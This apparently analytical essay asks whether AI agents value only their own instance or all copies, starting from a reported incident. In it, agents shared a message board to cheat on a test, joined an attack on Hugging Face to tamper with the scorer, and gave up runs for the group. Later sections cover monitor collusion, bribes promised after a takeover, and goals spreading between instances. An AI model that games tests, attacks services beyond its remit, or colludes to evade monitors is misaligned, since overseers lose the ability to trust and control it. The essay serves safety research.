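Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt examined the episode during six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that the agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company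 that hosts AI models and data.

Much of this conduct can be explained without a wide self. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. An agent that cared only about its own score could have that motive.

The sacrifices are harder to explain. The agents recruited some of the group to end their own runs so that the rest could learn about the scorer. *Liquid intelligence*, an essay on why the agents cooperated, quotes one case from the investigators' report. An agent promised to end its run, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the information would "save hundreds". The first agent noted that it was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, weighed this against fairness and the benefit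 to the others, and apparently decided to go through with it.

The agent probably gave up little, though. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail anyone who had clearly cheated, and this one had already seen an answer that it thought would disqualify it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it gave itself a 2% chance of still getting a score and expected the information to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others would then gain 3 successes on average for a loss of 0.02. An agent would accept that trade even if it cared about each of the others only 1/150 as much as about itself. The decision suggests some concern for the others, or some substitute for it, but falls far short of showing that the agent counted them as itself.

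Commentators have proposed at least three explanations for the cooperation:

| Explanation | What it explains well | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents identified with the group | They called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective" | Agents that used such words helped no more than those that didn't |
| They exchanged favours | They helped peers who might find a method useful to everyone | They helped just as much when nothing could come back to them |
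| Training had taught them teamwork | Some, though rarely, went on helping after finishing their own task | Models without such training behaved the same way |

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* explores the first explanation. It observes that agents tended to use neutral phrases such as "other agents" when they first discovered the board, and that some later wrote of a swarm. If others addressed an agent as a member of a swarm, it might start to describe itself that way and then address newcomers the same way, so the description could spread through the board. The essay suggests checking whether the language became more collective over time, and whether agents that used collective language were more willing to put the group first. The second check is needed because the language alone is evidence only of how agents describe themselves.

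A commenter on the essay preferred the second explanation, that an agent helped others because they might help it later. One agent's notes fit this explanation. It wrote that helping a peer wouldn't benefit its own task, but that the collective might still find a general method if someone freed up time. But an agent that ends its run can't receive help in return, so simple exchange doesn't explain the sacrifices.

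A policy could explain these choices. Before any of the 301 agents in the invented example knew which one would be disqualified, each had a 1 in 301 chance of losing two percentage points and a 300 in 301 chance of gaining one. Selfish agents would therefore all have favoured a rule that the disqualified agent gives up its run, as the copies do when they make a pact before the coin toss. An updateless agent with a fixed selfish goal would follow the rule without having agreed to it. According to *Liquid intelligence*, the closest thing to a consensus explanation in AI safety is the related idea that cooperation makes sense for agents who know they are dealing with copies of themselves. The reasoning quoted from the reluctant agent doesn't show it working this out, although its appeal to fairness is compatible with such a rule.

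*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* develops the third explanation. Its author finds it puzzling that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever gets reward, could produce agents that give reward up. The author conjectures that OpenAI had trained the model in cooperative groups, where an instance's sacrifice could raise the group's reward. This is compatible with Schoen's point about earlier research in which treating agents as reward-seekers predicted their behaviour well. Schoen says the models in that research almost certainly had no multi-agent training, whereas newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol presumably have had some.

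Developers may also have trained agents as a group by accident. Greenblatt mentions OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so some episodes that were supposed to be isolated were not. It isn't clear what this would have taught the model. If an agent read a useful message and then scored well, training would have reinforced reading the board. It would have reinforced posting for others only if the post brought a useful answer or happened to accompany a high score. Rewarding each agent separately would therefore have encouraged agents to use the board, and perhaps to exchange help on it, but would have discouraged helping others purely at the expense of their own scores.

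*Liquid intelligence* favours another account, in which the agents had no firm boundary between self and other. Training rewards a model for producing text that forms part of a successful piece of work, whoever started that work, so an agent that reads another's messages may absorb them into its own task. The essay uses this to explain why the agents helped one another but didn't confide in the people running the company, a difference that general altruism would not explain. If this account is right, it may be a mistake to ask which self the agents valued, because they had no stable answer. The account also predicts that the boundary would become firmer if training often set instances against each other.

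Some of the conduct could even come from goals that aren't about the agent itself. The agent that created the board passed its work to another agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The first agent might have regarded the second as its continuation, but an agent that only wanted the task done would also have handed the work over.

Two further details count against treating the group as a single self. First, the agents did not all run on the same weights. Most of the activity in the attack came from an unreleased internal model, but about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents helped the other model as readily as their own, a self that consists of one set of weights can't explain why they helped. Second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. That agent may have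 had the same weights as agents that joined in, so the difference in behavior could have come from what each had read and been asked to do.

### Other groups of agents

Similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate with other agents across separate evaluation runs. Coordination is therefore not unique to one company's training, though any of the motives proposed for the OpenAI agents could still explain it.

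Agents in a group can also work against one another. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating spread suddenly, and other agents tried to counter it. The agents' values may have conflicted, but agents that all wanted correct proofs could also have split this way if some mistook a trick for a solution.

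A cleaner test would give a model the copying choice itself, grade the two rewards separately, and leave the recipient no way to repay. The experimenters could vary whether the recipient shares the instance's weights, its character, its team or only its task, and record what the model calls itself in each case. If it gave only to instances with the same weights, whatever it called itself, that would be better evidence of a model-wide goal than anything from the message board. A model trying to protect its goal from change might still take the reward if it thought the test was part of its training.

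<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the section: the experiments in "The Artificial Self" are left out, including the one on a conversation partner's assumptions. The researcher's note says the paper was refused as "not to be used", with no looking elsewhere. The post labelled S4 reports the same experiments, so I took the refusal to cover it, along with the second-hand summary in S7. From S10 I used only that post's own finding. The original paper on the classifier result was not among the pages, so that result is told from Meinke's comment and the background page. -->

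## Whether designers should want AI systems with indexical values

An agent and its developers can have opposite interests in what it values. Suppose developers run two copies of an AI model, one working on a task and the other monitoring it. The worker cheats. If the monitor reports this, the monitor earns 1 unit of reward and the worker gets nothing. If the monitor stays silent, it earns nothing and the worker keeps 2 units. The monitor faces the copying choice. An earlier agent that cared equally about both copies would want the monitor to stay silent, and would rewrite it to do so if it could, but the developers want it to report the cheating and take the 1 unit.

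If the two copies were building parts of the same program, the developers might prefer them to help each other. So even if an agent has a good reason to drop its indexical values, it doesn't follow that people should build agents without them.

### Why a narrow self might be safer

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares fitness-seekers, which want to do well by the standards used in training, with schemers, whose instances share a goal that requires control of the world. A schemer's instances have a reason to cover for one another, whereas a fitness-seeker that wants reward only for its current episode would inform on another instance if that raised its own reward.

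A narrow self also limits how far ahead an instance has reason to plan. An instance that doesn't care about later episodes gains nothing by sabotaging a future system or by hiding its motives until developers trust it. If it wants to cheat, it has to do so during its own episode, so developers will probably notice. It might admit its motives in a test that rewards the admission. Computer scientists have proposed an extreme version of this design, in which the AI runs in a sealed room with an operator and the episode ends when the operator leaves. Power over the outside world would then come too late to raise the AI's reward.

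Developers can also find out more easily what a narrow self wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI whatever it wants that is easy to provide, as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers' control. To decide how much to give, developers would offer it a choice between a guaranteed outcome and, say, a 99% chance of the easily provided outcome it likes best, then adjust the guaranteed outcome until the AI was indifferent. If an instance only wants a high score on its own task, developers can repeat this on many tasks and keep their word every time. They can't keep their word across repeated offers if all instances want the company to store the model's weights permanently, because the company will either store them or not.

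Even with a narrow self, this procedure may not work smoothly. When its author tried it on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences.

### Being narrow and being cheap to satisfy

An AI that wants resources only for itself won't necessarily settle for a small share. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe. To keep it from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. This holds whether the AI wants the resources for itself or for all its instances.

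They therefore suggest training AIs to be averse to risk. Their example has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However rich it gets, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that if it cooperates there is a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

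which requires a payment of about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much to it.

The total wage bill depends on what "me" refers to. If every instance values money paid to any other instance as much as its own, 10 cents a day is enough for all of them together. If each cares only about its own money, paying 10,000 instances 10 cents each would cost $1,000 a day, which is still tiny compared with the value of their work. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every instance, which works in both cases.

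An AI can also be easy to satisfy without having indexical values. A commenter on the satiation proposal suggested training AIs to want a tungsten cube to stay on a particular executive's desk, with each year counting 21% less than the one before. All instances would want the same thing, so one cube would satisfy them all. However, anyone who could remove the cube could threaten every instance, and the instances would have a common reason to stop that person. Indexical values don't have this weakness, because nobody can threaten all the instances by taking away one object.

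### How a narrow self can fail

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai remarks that building selfish AIs would probably be a bad idea. He doesn't argue for this, because his subject is human selfishness, but his analysis suggests a reason. Two of the three selfish designs he describes would rewrite themselves if they could, so developers might build an AI whose instances compete with each other and end up with one that has a fixed goal, in wording the AI chose.

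A commenter on that post suggested that a selfish agent could also write a more powerful AI that cares about the agent. The new AI's goal would be non-indexical, so all its copies would work together. An instance that wanted only its own reward could therefore produce the united group that developers had hoped to avoid, if it had enough time and access within an episode.

Reflection could also broaden what a model counts as itself, if the model came to see the line between episodes as arbitrary. The researchers who speculated about this added that the model might empathise with other instances or conclude that egoism isn't tenable. A philosopher might approve of this change, but a developer who relied on instances to report one another would lose a safeguard. The model's new concern for other instances also might not extend to people.

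The change can start in a single instance. Redwood Research considers a case in which one instance picks up an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. That instance has a reason to spread its goal through shared memory files, messages or code. Instances that want reward only for the current episode have less reason to protect their own goal in later instances, so the ambitious goal may replace theirs. A test before release that finds only narrow values might therefore not predict what the instances will want months later.

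Selfish instances can also cooperate in exchange for reward. An ambitious AI could promise to reward them after a takeover, and the promise would be believable because keeping it would take almost none of a successful AI's resources. Suppose the monitor is certain to get 1 unit for reporting the worker. If conspirators offer it 3 units for staying silent and it thinks they have a 40% chance of being able to deliver, its expected reward for silence is 1.2 units, so it has reason to stay silent even if it doesn't care about the worker at all.

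Satisfying an AI's narrow preferences could make things worse if it also has other preferences. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy ones, the AI acts mostly on the ambitious ones, though it still has a strong reason to avoid being caught. An AI whose preferences are satisfied may also misbehave less, which gives developers fewer warnings. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs to reveal their misalignment, and a reply on Forethought's newsletter notes that this would avoid the damage warning shots would involve.

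None of these arrangements would reliably restrain an AI that was nearly certain it could take control. They are most useful for less powerful systems, which would have a serious chance of failing if they tried.

Giving an AI a narrow self also does little to improve work that people can't easily check. If an AI writes a safety plan and cares only about its score for that episode, it has no reason to correct a flaw that will appear a year later. A model that wants high scores for all its instances may be no better, since it also gains by hiding flaws. For this kind of work, developers need an AI that cares whether the work succeeds.

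### A shared goal can be a bad one

Removing indexical values stops copies from competing, but it doesn't determine what they will want. A thousand copies that all want as many paperclips as possible can trust one another with money, secrets and their own survival. Copies that each want paperclips for themselves are just as indifferent to people, but they may obstruct one another.

Suppose a plot among rival copies fails if any of them exposes it, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so for personal gain. A plot with ten participants stays secret about 35% of the time, and one with a hundred stays secret less than once in 30,000 times. Copies that share the plotters' goal would all stay silent, however many there were. The calculation overstates the protection that rivalry provides, because copies of one model tend to reason alike. If one decides that reporting isn't in its interest,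 the others probably will too.

Shulman describes superorganisms made up of emulations willing to die for a common aim. Copies of one saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, with as many as one officer for every other resident. According to Shulman, a government like this could ban weapons of mass destruction or enforce a liberal democratic constitution, but it could also create a permanent totalitarian state.

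He also suggests a safer use of the same technology. Two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams drawn from both states' lineages of copies. Each inspector could independently alert the outside world to a violation. The inspectors are dependable because they cooperate with their own lineage, and rivalry between the lineages keeps either from hiding a violation.

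Updateless reasoning doesn't make an AI trustworthy. A paperclip-maximising AI might promise people half the universe if they release it. If they can tell from its code whether it will keep the promise, it has a reason to be an agent that keeps it. If they can't tell, and would release it on a guess, it gains nothing by keeping the promise. An updateless AI would then take the whole universe, just as an AI that uses causal decision theory would.

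The interests of AI systems may matter too. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and endangering humanity. An AI without concern for itself might accept deletion calmly and be easier to control. But if its life has moral value, designing it not to object doesn't obviously make deleting it acceptable.

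### Making a theory permanent

Designers have a good safety reason to want some of an AI's properties to last. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that a general AI would have to analyse its own behaviour and that of any successor it builds, and an AI that changed itself could lose its safeguards. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself. They hope to extend such results to the trust between people and AI systems. One aim is corrigibility, which includes an AI's willingness to let people modify it or shut it down.

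But a safeguard usually isn't the only thing that has to last. Demski and colleagues point out that if an argument that the safeguard will last relies on other properties, those properties have to last too. If an AI keeps a safeguard because its values and decision theory approve of it, those values and that theory have to last as well, including any mistakes in them.

Wei Dai objects to building updateless decision theory into AIs for this reason. He no longer fully endorses the theory, and although he knows of no better specific alternative, he thinks someone may eventually find one. If he follows something like it in the future, he expects to do so because he believes at that point that it is right, not because he once committed to it. An AI with the theory built in would use it until it decided to stop, which it would never do if the theory is reflectively consistent.

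He had raised a similar concern years earlier. In 2007, as Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, shows, he was discussing a rule for forming beliefs that considers only computable possibilities. He feared that someone would program this rule into an AI, which would then never accept that anything uncomputable existed, whatever it observed. Bayes' theorem shows why. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

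P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

so if P(H) starts at zero, it stays at zero. A person might notice the problem and abandon the rule, but an AI that judged the rule by its own standards might see nothing wrong.

An updating agent can make this mistake too. An updateless agent can also be stuck with less extreme errors in its starting beliefs. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and the agent considers every degree of bias equally likely. It sees some practice tosses first. On heads, Omega asks it for $10, and on tails, Omega may give it $100. What the agent should do depends on how Omega decides:

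| What determines the payment on tails | What the updateless agent does |
|---|---|
| Whether it would pay after the practice tosses it actually saw | Estimates the bias from those tosses and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11 |
| How likely it is to pay, counting all the practice tosses it might have seen | Pays whatever it sees |

In the second case, the agent ignores the evidence because its starting beliefs imply that always paying is the best policy. But if those beliefs are wrong and Omega only uses coins that land tails once in a hundred tosses, always paying costs $8.90 per toss on average, and no run of heads will make the agent stop paying.

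The problem is harder for real AI systems because they start reasoning before they have worked out the consequences of what they know. Demski and colleagues say that such an agent's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. They want an updateless agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, but they don't yet know how to guarantee this. They also observe that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

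A contributor to *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* doubts that there is a final set of values to make permanent. If values are adaptations to an environment that includes society and culture, they will keep changing as long as people do. Someone who believes moral questions have fixed answers could reject this view and still worry about choosing the wrong answers too early.

One compromise is to make only the ability to accept corrections permanent. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent with a built-in "container" reward function, designed to help the agent accept updates to its goals more safely. But an agent that judges the future by its present goal usually has a reason to resist such updates. If the container fails to remove that reason, this flaw may be as permanent as the one the container was meant to prevent.

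### Which choices developers could undo

Whether developers can undo a choice depends on how much control they still have when they discover the mistake.

| Choice | Can developers undo it? | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Grading instances separately or as a team | Usually, by training the model again | The model protects its goal, or copies are running beyond their reach |
| Giving an instance the score it wants | Yes, by ending the policy | Broken promises may make later deals impossible |
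| Letting instances share memories | Only partly | An ambitious goal may already have spread |
| Putting a changeable goal inside a fixed container | They can change the goal, if the container works | The container itself has a flaw |
| Giving AIs legal autonomy | With difficulty | The AIs may have gained wealth and political influence |
| Building fixed values and an updateless theory into an AI that controls its own code | Probably not | The AI has no reason of its own to accept the change |
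| Handing government to copies with one shared aim | Perhaps never | The copies police anyone who might replace them |

Redwood Research similarly compares satisfying AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy with granting AIs legal autonomy. Satisfying these preferences requires only small, local changes to how developers run a model, and doesn't give ambitious AIs the right to outcompete people in the economy.

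For systems that people can still retrain, this favours starting with narrow self-concern over uniting every instance behind a goal that nobody has verified. Developers could later widen that self-concern by rewarding instances as a team. Dividing a united group would be much harder if its members were already protecting their shared goal. But self-concern may also widen unintentionally, so developers would have to keep testing the instances after release and limit how they communicate. They would also need to keep an earlier version of the weights and be able to shut down every instance of the later one.
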